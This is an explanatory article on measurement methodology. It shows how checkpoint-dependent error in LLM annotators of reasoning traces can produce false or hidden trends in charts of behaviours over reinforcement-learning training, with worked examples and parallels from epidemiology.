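# Annotation error that changes across training checkpoints and the false trends it produces

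## What does a chart of a behaviour over training measure?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the answer. The score is often simple. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten open models with the same recipe and gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

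Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, set out how a widely used algorithm, GRPO, turns such scores into an update. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, with scores R₁ to R_G, and attempt i gets an "advantage":

A_i = (R_i − mean of the G scores) / (standard deviation of the G scores)

The update raises the probability of the words in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that has started checking its sums gets the same reward as one that has only started writing twice as much, if both are right equally often. To find out what training changed besides the success rate, researchers have to look at what the model writes.

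A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. A *trace* is everything the model writes while working on one task, including its reasoning and tool calls, plus the results the tools return. A tool call is text in a fixed format that makes an outside program act, for instance by running code or searching the web. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in tool-using models, represents a trace as a first observation followed by triples (r, a, o) in order of time, where r is reasoning, a is an action and o is the observation that results.

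In an invented example, the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and hidden tests determine the reward. The model writes that the median is the middle value once the list is in order. It then uses a tool to run a function that sorts the list and returns the item at position n/2, where n is the length of the list. The tool returns an error because a position must be a whole number. The model writes that it should round down, changes the code, and runs the function on the list 3, 1, 2. The tool returns 2, and the model submits its work. The function is wrong for lists of even length, so the tests fail and the reward is 0.

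Two careful people could disagree about whether this trace contains backtracking, because the model changed something after an error but kept its approach. They could also disagree about whether it contains verification, because the model tried the function on one list but wrote nothing about whether 2 was the right answer. A training run also produces far more traces than any two people will read.

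### From traces to a plotted line

Researchers therefore use a second language model, the *annotator*, to read the traces. The procedure varies little from paper to paper. Researchers choose a fixed set of tasks and run the model being trained on them at each checkpoint. They insert each trace into the same prompt, which defines the behaviours, usually gives an example sentence for each, and asks the annotator to reply in a set format. A short script extracts the labels from the reply. The researchers then reduce each checkpoint's labels to one number per behaviour and connect each behaviour's numbers with a line across checkpoints.

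Researchers make that last reduction in different ways. Some plot the mean count, which is the number of times a behaviour occurs in an average trace. Others plot the share of traces that contain the behaviour at all. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) plots the share, so a response with five subgoals counts once for subgoal setting. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) uses a third measure, plotting each behaviour as a fraction of all the behaviours that GPT-4.1-mini found in 480 responses. The model in that paper already backtracked in nearly every response before training began, so a line showing the share of traces with backtracking would stay near the top of the chart.

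The three measures can show different trends for the same traces. Suppose 40 of every 100 traces contain a check at both the first and last checkpoints, the number of checks in each of those traces doubles, and every other behaviour triples. The share of traces with a check stays flat, the mean number of checks per trace doubles, and checks fall as a fraction of all behaviours. All three lines would be correct, so it helps to ask which quantity an annotator was supposed to estimate before asking whether it is accurate.

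### The Countdown charts

Many later charts follow the design of *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), a study of why two models of about the same size benefit so unequally from the same training. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, both small and openly available, were trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each model trained for 250 steps with the PPO algorithm, making four attempts per puzzle. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for correct format.

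Qwen and Llama started at a similar low level. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and by the end it solved about 60% of the puzzles, compared with 30% for Llama.

To find out what had changed, Gandhi and colleagues chose four behaviours: verification (checking results), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting (splitting the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the target back to the given numbers). GPT-4o-mini annotated each trace by answering one question per behaviour. Each question came with sample sentences from Countdown, such as a remark that a sequence gives 1 and that 1 does not equal 22. GPT-4o-mini reported the number of distinct occurrences of each behaviour, and the charts show the mean of these counts over training.

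The paper interprets the charts as showing that Qwen's improvement coincided with the emergence of the behaviours, especially verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of any of them. It also makes the stronger claim that the behaviours are a cause of successful training, based on evidence other than the charts. When Llama was fine-tuned on 1,000 worked puzzles rich in the behaviours and then trained as before, it matched or beat Qwen, even if the worked puzzles ended in wrong answers. When it was fine-tuned on empty or filler reasoning instead, it stayed at roughly 30 to 35%.

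The claim that Qwen's behaviours emerged along with its accuracy depends on counts made by the annotator, GPT-4o-mini. So does the finding that later training strengthened backtracking and verification in the fine-tuned Llama and weakened the other two behaviours. The comparison between kinds of fine-tuning hardly depends on the annotator, because Gandhi and colleagues specified the behaviours in advance. The success rates don't depend on it at all, because a program checks the arithmetic.

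Gandhi and colleagues present the pipeline as a reliable way to identify the behaviours, but they report no error rate for those counts and no comparison with human labels. They say they chose GPT-4o-mini to balance cost and capability. They set its sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its replies and makes the counts repeatable, but the counts can still be wrong. They also mention, without connecting it to the counts, that late in training Qwen moved from stating its checks in words to trying one solution after another without comment.

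### The same method since then

Other researchers quickly adopted the design. Zeng and colleagues replaced backward chaining with enumeration (going through all the cases), had GPT-4o annotate the responses, and plotted the share that contained each behaviour. For Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% on a set of olympiad problems. They describe this increase as reflection emerging from scratch.

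Zeng and colleagues also compared two ways of labelling the same training run, which is less common. In the responses of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a keyword search found that words such as "recheck" and "wait" stayed rare throughout, while the behaviours that GPT-4o marked rose steeply. After reading some of the marked responses themselves, they concluded that the keyword search was missing real behaviour. They are probably mostly right, but one of their printed examples is doubtful. They describe it as implicit verification because, they say, the model recalculates a dot product and two magnitudes before finding an angle. The printed solution calculates each of these only once, which is necessary to solve the problem. A stricter reader would call this ordinary working and count the mark as a mistake.

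Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to track the same four behaviours on competition problems in 2026, again plotting them as lines over training. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) applies the method to tool use, with a language model identifying information verification, error recovery and two other behaviours in the traces of models that search the web. Some behaviours in tool-use traces need no annotator; *LEGO-RL* (2026) finds the behaviours on its list with a deterministic scan of the transcripts. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), which trains a model that takes images as input, uses Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to count six behaviours in 698 reasoning traces. The presence of result verification fell by 6.6 percentage points with gaze-guided training and rose by 25.7 points without it, a contrast reported with p <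 0.001. Such a p-value accounts for chance in which traces were sampled, but not for any difference in how well the annotator read the two models' writing.

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully specified annotator of the group. Before ordinary reinforcement learning, it adds a training stage in which a judge model gives partial credit for progress towards a known solution. To see how this changed the model's reasoning, *ExpRL* sent each full response to Claude Sonnet 4 with a long rubric and got back 21 labelled fields. Twelve cover the type of solution, such as casework or recursion, and nine cover behaviours. Most fields are yes or no, but self-interruption and self-correction are counts. Many definitions include an exclusion to prevent false positives. For example, "actually" used as filler doesn't count as self-correction, and referring to earlier work without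 changing direction doesn't count as backtracking.

Xiang and colleagues stress that the annotator did all the labelling, with no keyword matching or hand-written rules. They averaged the labels over the responses to each problem, compared the averages with those of the untrained model, and counted the problems on which a behaviour had become more or less common. Verification, self-correction and backtracking all increased. This comparison is a chart with two checkpoints, and it has the same structure as charts with many. The paper gives no error rate for this annotator either.

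Xiang and colleagues define verification as putting the answer back into the original problem after deriving it, while Gandhi and colleagues define it as checking intermediate results. A trace that checks every step but never tests its final answer contains verification under Gandhi's definition but not under Xiang's. The true frequency of a behaviour therefore depends on the rubric's definition. It is the frequency a reader would find by applying that definition without mistakes.

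### Counting the annotator's mistakes

With a definition fixed, every trace either contains the behaviour or lacks it, and the annotator either marks the trace or leaves it unmarked. Take 1,000 traces from one checkpoint, with invented numbers:

| | Contain the behaviour | Lack the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the annotator | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not marked | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

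The **true rate**, θ, is the share of traces that contain the behaviour (100 in 1,000, or 10%). The **annotated rate**, p, is the share that the annotator marks (125 in 1,000, or 12.5%). The chart shows p, but its readers want to know θ.

**Recall**, also called sensitivity and written Se, is the share of traces containing the behaviour that the annotator marks. Here it is 80 in 100, or 80%. The **false-positive rate**, written f, is the share of traces lacking the behaviour that the annotator marks anyway: 45 in 900, or 5%. (Medical papers usually give specificity, which is 1 − f, here 95%.)

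**Precision** is the share of marked traces that contain the behaviour, here 80 in 125, or 64%. Researchers can estimate it by reading a handful of marked traces, as Zeng and colleagues did. It doesn't account for the 20 traces the annotator missed, and reading marked traces won't find them. Precision also changes with how common the behaviour is, even if recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 5%. If half of the 1,000 traces contain the behaviour, the annotator marks 400 correctly and 25 wrongly, and precision is 94%. If only 10 do, it marks about 8 correctly and 50 wrongly, and precision is about 14%.

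Plain accuracy can also make an annotator look better than it is. The annotator in the table gets 935 of 1,000 traces right, but an annotator that never marked anything would get 900 right.

**Youden's J** avoids this by subtracting the false-positive rate from recall. Here, J = Se − f = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. J is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that marks traces without regard to the behaviour, however many it marks.

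Xiang and colleagues measured something equivalent for a different model in their system, the judge that gives partial credit. They report its "misplacement rate", the average of the false-positive rate and the share of correct solutions that the judge marks down. In the terms above, this is (f + 1 − Se)/2, or (1 − J)/2. On mathematics, a judge built on Qwen3-4B had a rate of 17.8% (J ≈ 0.64) when it saw the right reference solution, 39.2% (J ≈ 0.22) without a reference, and 50.4% (J practically zero) with the reference for a different problem. These figures show how much the same judge's accuracy can change with the text it is given, but they can't stand in for the behaviour annotator's error because they concern whether a solution is correct.

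All of these measures suit charts of the share of traces that contain a behaviour. A mean count per trace can be wrong in more ways, because an annotator may correctly mark a trace as containing checks but count five where there are three.

In the table, p is 12.5% and θ is 10%. If recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 5% throughout training, each one-point rise in θ raises p by 0.75 points on average. A chart of p then has the wrong level and too shallow a slope, but it still shows correctly whether the behaviour is becoming more or less common. People who read a trend from such a chart therefore assume that the annotator's error rates are the same at every checkpoint. When recall or the false-positive rate differs between checkpoints, the annotator has *checkpoint-dependent error*. Epidemiologists call the same problem differential misclassification when it affects comparisons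 between groups of patients. Gandhi and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues report neither rate for their behaviour annotators at any checkpoint, so their readers have to take the assumption on trust.

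## How can changing annotation error create or hide a trend?

Two kinds of marks make up the annotated rate. A share θ of the traces at a checkpoint contain the behaviour, and the annotator marks a fraction Se of them. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lack the behaviour, and the annotator marks a fraction f of them by mistake. Adding the correct and mistaken marks gives:

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·f

For the 1,000 traces in the earlier table, this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125. Because J = Se − f, the equation simplifies to p = f + J·θ. If the error rates are fixed, p plotted against θ is a straight line with intercept f and slope J.

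*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Missed traces and false positives cancel when the true rate θ equals f / (f + 1 − Se). With recall (Se) of 80% and a false-positive rate (f) of 5%, they cancel at a true rate of 20%. At those error rates, a behaviour in 10% of traces appears to be in 12.5%, and a behaviour in 50% appears to be in 42.5%.

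### Constant error shrinks a trend

Suppose recall and the false-positive rate are the same at two checkpoints. Subtracting the earlier p from the later one removes f, which leaves:

Δp = J·Δθ

where Δ means the later value minus the earlier one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this result for comparisons between two models. If J is between 0 and 1, the annotated change is smaller than the true change but has the same sign. If J is 0, the line is flat whatever the model does. Only a negative J can reverse the trend, and that requires an annotator that marks traces without the behaviour more often than traces with it.

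With J at 0.75, a true rise from 10% to 40% appears as a rise from 12.5% to 35%, or 22.5 points instead of 30. The ratio is distorted more than the difference here, because the behaviour became four times as common but appears to have become only 2.8 times as common. If the annotator made no false positives, the ratio would be correct even with poor recall, because p would be θ multiplied by the same constant at each checkpoint.

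These results describe expected rates, but measured rates also have sampling noise. If J is only 0.2, a ten-point rise in θ moves p by two points. With 500 traces per checkpoint and p near 30%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so chance could easily make the measured rate look flat or even falling. A weak annotator can therefore hide a real trend even if its error rates never change.

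### Splitting a change into three parts

When the error rates change, an identity separates the effect of that change from the effect of any change in the behaviour. The change in a product equals the average of the first factor times the change in the second, plus the average of the second factor times the change in the first. Multiplying out both sides confirms that this is exact.

Applied to θ·Se, the identity gives average recall times Δθ, plus average θ times ΔSe. Applied to (1 − θ)·f, it gives average (1 − θ) times Δf, minus the average false-positive rate times Δθ. Collecting the terms in Δθ gives:

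Δp = J̄·Δθ + θ̄·ΔSe + (1 − θ̄)·Δf

where a bar means the average of the two checkpoints. The term J̄·Δθ is the real change in the behaviour, shrunk by the annotator's average J. The term θ̄·ΔSe comes from the annotator finding a larger or smaller fraction of the traces that contain the behaviour. The term (1 − θ̄)·Δf comes from the annotator wrongly marking a larger or smaller fraction of the traces that lack it. Nothing in the last two terms requires the model's behaviour to change at all.

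Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds the same two error terms when an estimate is corrected with one model's error rates in place of another's. Again, θ weights the difference in recall and 1 − θ weights the difference in specificity. Here, both terms are also divided by J, because the correction undoes the shrinkage.

The table applies the split to three invented cases, with arrows running from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

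| | False rise | Hidden rise | Reversed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate θ | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
| Recall Se | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.50 |
| False-positive rate f | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Annotated rate p | 0.125 → 0.215 | 0.220 → 0.215 | 0.220 → 0.185 |
| J̄·Δθ | 0 | +0.070 | +0.065 |
| θ̄·ΔSe | 0 | −0.075 | −0.100 |
| (1 − θ̄)·Δf | +0.090 | 0 | 0 |
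| Δp | +0.090 | −0.005 | −0.035 |

In the false rise, 100 of every 1,000 traces contain the behaviour at both checkpoints, and the annotator correctly marks 80 of them each time. The number of traces it marks by mistake rises from 45 to 135, which brings the total marked from 125 to 215. The chart therefore shows the behaviour becoming 72% more common, although it has not changed. A significance test would not catch this error, because with 1,000 traces per checkpoint the nine-point rise is more than five times its standard error. Labelling more traces would only make the false result look more certain.

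A fall in the annotator's recall can hide a rise in the behaviour. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces from the first checkpoint contain the behaviour and the annotator finds 180 of them, a recall of 90%. At a later checkpoint, 300 of 1,000 traces contain it, but recall has fallen to 60%, so the annotator again finds 180. A reader of the chart would conclude that training had not affected the behaviour, when the behaviour had become 50% more common. If recall fell below 60%, to 50% for example, the chart would show a decline even though the behaviour had increased.

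Changing annotation error can produce these effects without a sudden jump. If the false-positive rate climbs by one point at each of ten successive checkpoints, the false rise is a smooth line that gains 0.9 points each time and looks just like gradual learning.

The two error terms can also cancel or add up. An annotator that becomes worse at reading the traces may miss more of the behaviour and also mark more traces wrongly. The lower recall reduces p and the extra false positives increase it, so p may barely change. An annotator that becomes more willing to mark anything gains both recall and false positives, and both increase p. If recall and the false positive rate each rise by five points, p rises by exactly five points whatever θ is, while J stays the same. A stable J therefore doesn't show that the error is stable. Fiedler proposes reporting the difference in J between compared models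 as a warning sign, and rightly adds that a difference near zero does not by itself justify treating their error rates as shared.

### A reversal in real data

Fiedler's experiment is a real example that compares two models rather than two checkpoints, but the algebra is the same. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judge models then read each answer's reasoning, with the final letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key.

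On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of both judges showed it behind Qwen, by 12.7 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points with Gemma 4 31B. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

Fiedler's error rates for Gemma 4 31B show where the reversal came from. This judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It also accepted 44.7% of Qwen's incorrect answers and 56.5% of Gemma 3's. If we treat Qwen as the earlier checkpoint and Gemma 3 as the later one, the three terms are about +1.7 points for the real difference, −17.0 for recall and +3.0 for false positives. The recall term is about ten times as large as the real difference and has the opposite sign. Together the terms add up to −12.2, close to the −11.5 that the judge produced. A small gap is expected because Fiedler estimated the error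 rates on a separate third of the questions.

In the same paper, the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points on law questions, close to the true gap of 2.6, even though it overestimated both models' accuracy. It rated them about 72% and 70% accurate when they were really 33% and 31% accurate. Its J was 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so constant error would have shrunk the gap to about 0.4 points. The rest of the measured gap must have come from unequal error or chance.

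These models come from different developers, and the judges were poor at the task. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run probably produce much more similar text, so a 23-point gap in recall between them would be surprising. It would be less surprising between the first and last checkpoints, which are usually the ones compared to support a claim about training.

### Rare behaviours and common ones

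The weights θ̄ and 1 − θ̄ determine whether a change in recall or an equal change in the false-positive rate affects p more. For a behaviour in 5% of traces, a ten-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 9.5 points to p, while a ten-point fall in recall removes only half a point. For a behaviour in 95% of traces, the same rise adds half a point and the same fall removes 9.5 points. The two effects are the same size when the behaviour is in half of the traces.

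When a behaviour is very rare, most marks may be mistakes. In the earlier case, 1% of traces contained the behaviour and precision was about 14%. If someone tracks the rate of marks across checkpoints to catch the first signs of a new behaviour, they are mostly tracking the false-positive rate.

The relative importance of false positives and recall can change within a single chart. In the run where Zeng and colleagues reported verification rising from almost 0% to about 50%, a change in the false-positive rate would have affected the measured rate, p, far more than an equal change in recall at the start, and about as much by the end. In the study of length-based rewards, the model already backtracked in nearly every response, so recall matters most. If a behaviour stays in 95% of traces but recall falls from 95% to 80%, p falls by about 14 points, which could be mistaken for a real decline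 in the behaviour.

The same asymmetry appears in medical research. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates studies that compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A group's odds of infection are the number infected divided by the number not infected, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The paper measures bias as the estimated odds ratio divided by the true one, so 1 means no bias. With no false positives, recall of 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other gave a median bias of 1.09 or 0.96, depending on which group had the higher recall. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive, the median bias ranged from 1.08 to 1.38. A false positive rate of 1% could therefore bias the estimate more than a five-point difference in recall, probably because most people in such a study, especially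 the vaccinated, are uninfected, which leaves few infections for the test to miss.

The 50% rule is specific to differences in rates. Martin's *Example of Misclassification Bias* describes plots for a risk ratio, which divides the risk in one group by the risk in another. In those plots, recall has the larger influence once about a quarter of the people have the exposure under study. Researchers who report a change as a ratio, such as a behaviour that "doubled", can't assume that the 50% rule applies.

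### Why precision is a poor guide

Precision equals θ·Se / p, so it depends on the true rate θ as well as on the annotator's error. A difference in estimated precision between an early checkpoint and a late one therefore doesn't prove that the annotator's error has changed.

An annotator's precision rises when the behaviour becomes more common, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. With recall fixed at 80% and the false-positive rate at 5%, precision is 64% when 10% of traces contain the behaviour and 0.32 / 0.35, or about 91%, when 40% do. Someone who read 100 marked traces from each checkpoint would find about 36 mistakes in the first batch and 9 in the second, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the annotator had become better at reading the model's writing.

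Stable precision doesn't guarantee an accurate trend either. In the hidden rise, precision goes from 82% to 84% while recall falls by 30 points. The mistakes that hid the trend are all in traces the annotator left unmarked, and precision is calculated only from marked traces.

If the error rates are constant and J is above zero, p and precision both move in the same direction as θ. So if p rises while precision falls by more than chance would explain, at least one error rate must have changed. This happens in the false rise, where precision drops from 64% to 37% as p rises.

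Precision can also mislead researchers when they choose an annotator. Collot and colleagues tested two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which violated a safety rule. Judge A had a precision of 32% and a J of 0.61, while Judge B had a precision of 41%, a J of 0.49 and higher plain accuracy. A true ten-point difference between models would appear as 6.1 points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B, so they recommend choosing by J or by balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2.

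They support this with 100,000 simulated comparisons, in which balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. But each simulated judge kept the same recall and false-positive rate across all the models it judged. The advice is sound when error is constant. For a chart over training, an annotator whose J is somewhat lower but hardly changes could be the better choice, because an error that only shrinks the trend is much less dangerous than one that adds a false slope.

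### Differential misclassification

Epidemiologists have studied this distinction for decades. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines misclassification as non-differential when the probability of a wrong label is the same in the groups being compared. Error that changes across checkpoints is therefore differential. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for rating studies of how common workplace hazards are, notes that non-differential error biases even a single estimate of prevalence, but differential error is the bigger problem for comparisons.

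Martin's *Measurement Bias* gives examples of measurement error that is the same in both groups and error that differs between them. Suppose the true odds ratio between an exposure and a disease is 4.0, and about 8% of healthy people have the exposure. If the measurement has 90% recall and 90% specificity in both groups, the study finds an odds ratio of 2.2. This association is much weaker than the true one but in the same direction. If recall differs between the sick and the healthy, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on which group has the better recall.

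Martin's *Example of Differential Misclassification Bias* describes a case from the Nurses' Health Study, which followed a large group of American nurses for years. Researchers asked women who had recently learned that they had melanoma, a skin cancer, how well they could tan, and asked women without melanoma the same question. The odds of melanoma were 1.6 times as high among women who reported little or no ability to tan as among women who reported tanning more easily. But all of these women had also answered the question at the start of the study, and those earlier answers showed no association.

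Weinstock, Colditz and colleagues (1991), in *Recall (report) bias and reliability in the retrospective assessment of melanoma risk*, found that women newly diagnosed with melanoma tended to report less ability to tan than they had before the diagnosis (p = 0.035). Tanning ability shouldn't change after a diagnosis, so the change was probably in their reports. The statistical evidence is not overwhelming, but the study measured the same trait in the same people before and after the event that might have distorted their reports, a comparison that most charts over training lack.

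In the study, the women without melanoma answered consistently, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two questionnaires, but this did not reveal the distorted answers of the women with melanoma. Likewise, checking an annotator only on traces from the starting model does not show whether its error changes at later checkpoints. The women with melanoma gave distorted answers to one question but showed no shift in how they reported their hair colour on the same questionnaire (p = 0.8). Even if there is evidence that an annotator's error is stable for verification, it may not be stable for backtracking.

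Measurement error does not always weaken results, so a visible trend is not necessarily safe to believe. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) calls the belief that it only weakens them a widespread misconception. The belief holds for a simple comparison with constant error, where Δp = J·Δθ. It can fail when a regression includes several variables or uses a non-linear model, even if the errors are unrelated to those variables. For example, it can fail when a researcher tests whether verification predicts success after adjusting for trace length.

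TeBlunthuis and colleagues give an example based on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, agreed with the human labels for 92% of the comments, but it was more likely to wrongly mark a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. A regression using Perspective's labels found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, while the same regression using the human labels found no detectable relationship.

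### The same accuracy, different effects

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test how much the arrangement of annotation errors matters compared with their number. Half of the patients received a new antibiotic and half an older drug, and an annotator labeled whether each patient had an adverse event, such as a rash. The new drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which means it multiplied the odds of an event by about 2.7. Yang and Wang then estimated the effect from the labels of three simulated annotators.

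| Annotator | Overall accuracy | Events missed, older drug | Events missed, new drug | Estimated effect (true: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 15% | 15% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 93.6% | 1% | 25% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 30% | 3% | 1.43 |

Annotator 1 flipped 15% of all labels at random, so it wrongly recorded an event for 15% of the patients who had none. It made more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, yet its labels gave the estimate closest to the true effect. Annotators 2 and 3 were almost equally accurate, but the labels from one hid most of the effect and those from the other exaggerated it.

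In this example, about 30% of patients on the older drug and 50% on the new one have an adverse event. If the older drug stands for an early checkpoint and the new drug for a late one, the true rise is 20 points. Annotator 1 has a constant J of 0.70, so it measures a rise of about 14 points. Annotator 2's recall falls by 24 points between the two checkpoints, so it measures a rise of only about 8 points. Annotator 3's recall increases by 27 points, so it measures a rise of about 27 points.

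Constant error is enough to get the direction of a trend right, but not its size. Yang and Wang's condition for an unbiased estimate is stricter, requiring mistakes to average to zero within every group so that false positives exactly offset missed events. An annotator with fixed, imperfect error rates can meet that condition at only one true rate, the crossover point that Lee and colleagues describe.

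They also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, the effect on essay scores was 0.44 with the human labels and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' labels. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' (0.73) gave only a modest effect, while the model that gave the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65. Agreement with humans across all the essays poorly predicted how well a model would measure the difference between the two groups.

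The other study tested whether Russian state television mentions officials more often in good economic news than in bad. The original labels gave a positive difference of about 0.24. Labels from several language models reproduced this result, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave a difference with the opposite sign. The original labels came from crowd workers, so the disagreement alone can't prove which annotators were wrong. But every annotator read the same news reports, so at least one set of labels gave the wrong sign.

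## Why would the same annotator make different errors as training proceeds?

An annotator's chance of making a mistake depends on the trace it reads. For example, it is more likely to miss a check when the model redoes a sum without comment halfway through a long trace than when the model first writes "let me check this." Reinforcement learning changes how often the model writes each kind of trace, so the annotator's average error can change even if researchers keep the same annotator and prompt and its chance of error on each kind of trace stays fixed.

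Suppose we sort the traces that contain a behaviour into types. Let w₁ be the share of these traces that belong to type 1 and Se₁ the annotator's recall on that type, and so on for the other types. Average recall is then a weighted mean:

Se = w₁·Se₁ + w₂·Se₂ + …

The false-positive rate f is also a weighted mean, but its weights are the shares of each type among traces that lack the behaviour.

In the invented example below, 300 of the 1,000 traces at each checkpoint contain a check. At both checkpoints, the annotator marks a check in 90% of the traces where the model states its check in words, 40% of those where it checks silently, and 5% of those with no check.

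| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a stated check (marked) | 270 (243) | 90 (81) |
| Traces with a silent check (marked) | 30 (12) | 210 (84) |
| Traces with no check (marked) | 700 (35) | 700 (35) |
| All marked traces | 290 | 200 |
| Average recall | 85% | 55% |

The annotated rate falls from 29% to 20%, although the model checks its work in exactly as many traces as before.

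With two types, the change in average recall equals the change in one type's share multiplied by the difference in recall between the types:

ΔSe = Δw₁·(Se₁ − Se₂)

Here, the share of stated checks falls by 60 points and the recall gap is 50 points, so average recall falls by 30 points. Average recall changes noticeably only when both factors are large. If the share shifts by 20 points and the recall gap is 10 points, average recall moves by 2 points, which few charts would show. Researchers have mostly documented the two factors separately, showing either that annotators' errors depend on some feature of the text or that training changes that feature.

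An annotator's errors can also differ greatly between behaviours. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B and one person labelled the same 56 steps from eight tool-use traces. The person marked 11 steps as planning and 11 as retrieval, while the model marked 22 and 5. We can work out how far their labels overlapped from these counts and the paper's values for Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance. If the person was always right, the model found 7 of the 11 planning steps and wrongly marked 15 of the other 45. For retrieval, it found 4 of the 11 steps and wrongly marked 1 of the other 45.

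The sample is tiny, and a second person might well have disagreed with the first. Still, the errors of an annotator like this would mostly be labeling planning where there was none and missing real retrieval. If training made the traces harder to label, the measured rate of planning could rise while the measured rate of retrieval fell.

### Longer traces give more chances for a mistake

Reinforcement learning often makes traces much longer. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained from it by reinforcement learning. On 500 mathematics questions, the average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average incorrect response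 grew from 1,039 to 8,206.

Some of this growth in length may have little to do with reasoning. The original GRPO algorithm divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes wrong answers to become longer. Zeng and colleagues removed the division, so the division can't explain the growth in their runs.

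Longer traces can raise the false-positive rate by giving the annotator more text to misread. If each step of a trace that lacks the behaviour has a chance q of causing a false mark, and these chances are independent, a trace with n steps gets at least one false mark with probability:

f = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.002, the annotator wrongly marks 3.9% of 20-step traces and 18.1% of 100-step traces. If 10% of traces contain the behaviour at both lengths and recall is 80%, the annotated rate rises from 11.5% to 24.3%, so the behaviour appears to more than double even though only the trace length changed. Mean counts are also inflated, because the average number of false marks in a trace without the behaviour rises from 0.04 to 0.2.

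An error rate that seems tolerable for single steps can be too high for whole traces. GPT-OSS-120B made 15 false planning marks in 45 steps, so q is one third. The traces in that sample averaged seven steps. If mistakes were independent, about 94% of seven-step traces with no planning would get at least one planning mark. Real mistakes probably cluster, because an annotator that misreads a phrase once is likely to misread it again in the same trace. If so, the false-positive rate should grow more slowly with trace length than the formula predicts.

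Errors compound in the same way when researchers combine several responses. Liu and colleagues count a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of the model's eight responses contains it. With a false-positive rate of 5% per response and independent mistakes, they would count about 34% of questions with no self-reflection as having it.

Recall can rise with length too. If the annotator has a 50% chance of finding each check, it marks half of the traces that contain one check but 87.5% of those that contain three. So if a model checked more often, but only in traces where it would already have checked once, it would appear to check in a larger share of its traces.

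But an annotator can also miss a single check among the hundreds of other steps in a long trace, which would lower recall. Liu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini, their annotator for self-reflection, can misclassify responses, particularly long and complex ones. They give no error rates for different lengths, and length can't explain the error in their example, because the response is only a few sentences long. The question asks for the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. The response rejects 496 because it is not a multiple of 3, accepts 492, and prints the answer twice. GPT-4o-mini marked this as self-reflection, which Liu and colleagues consider a mistake.

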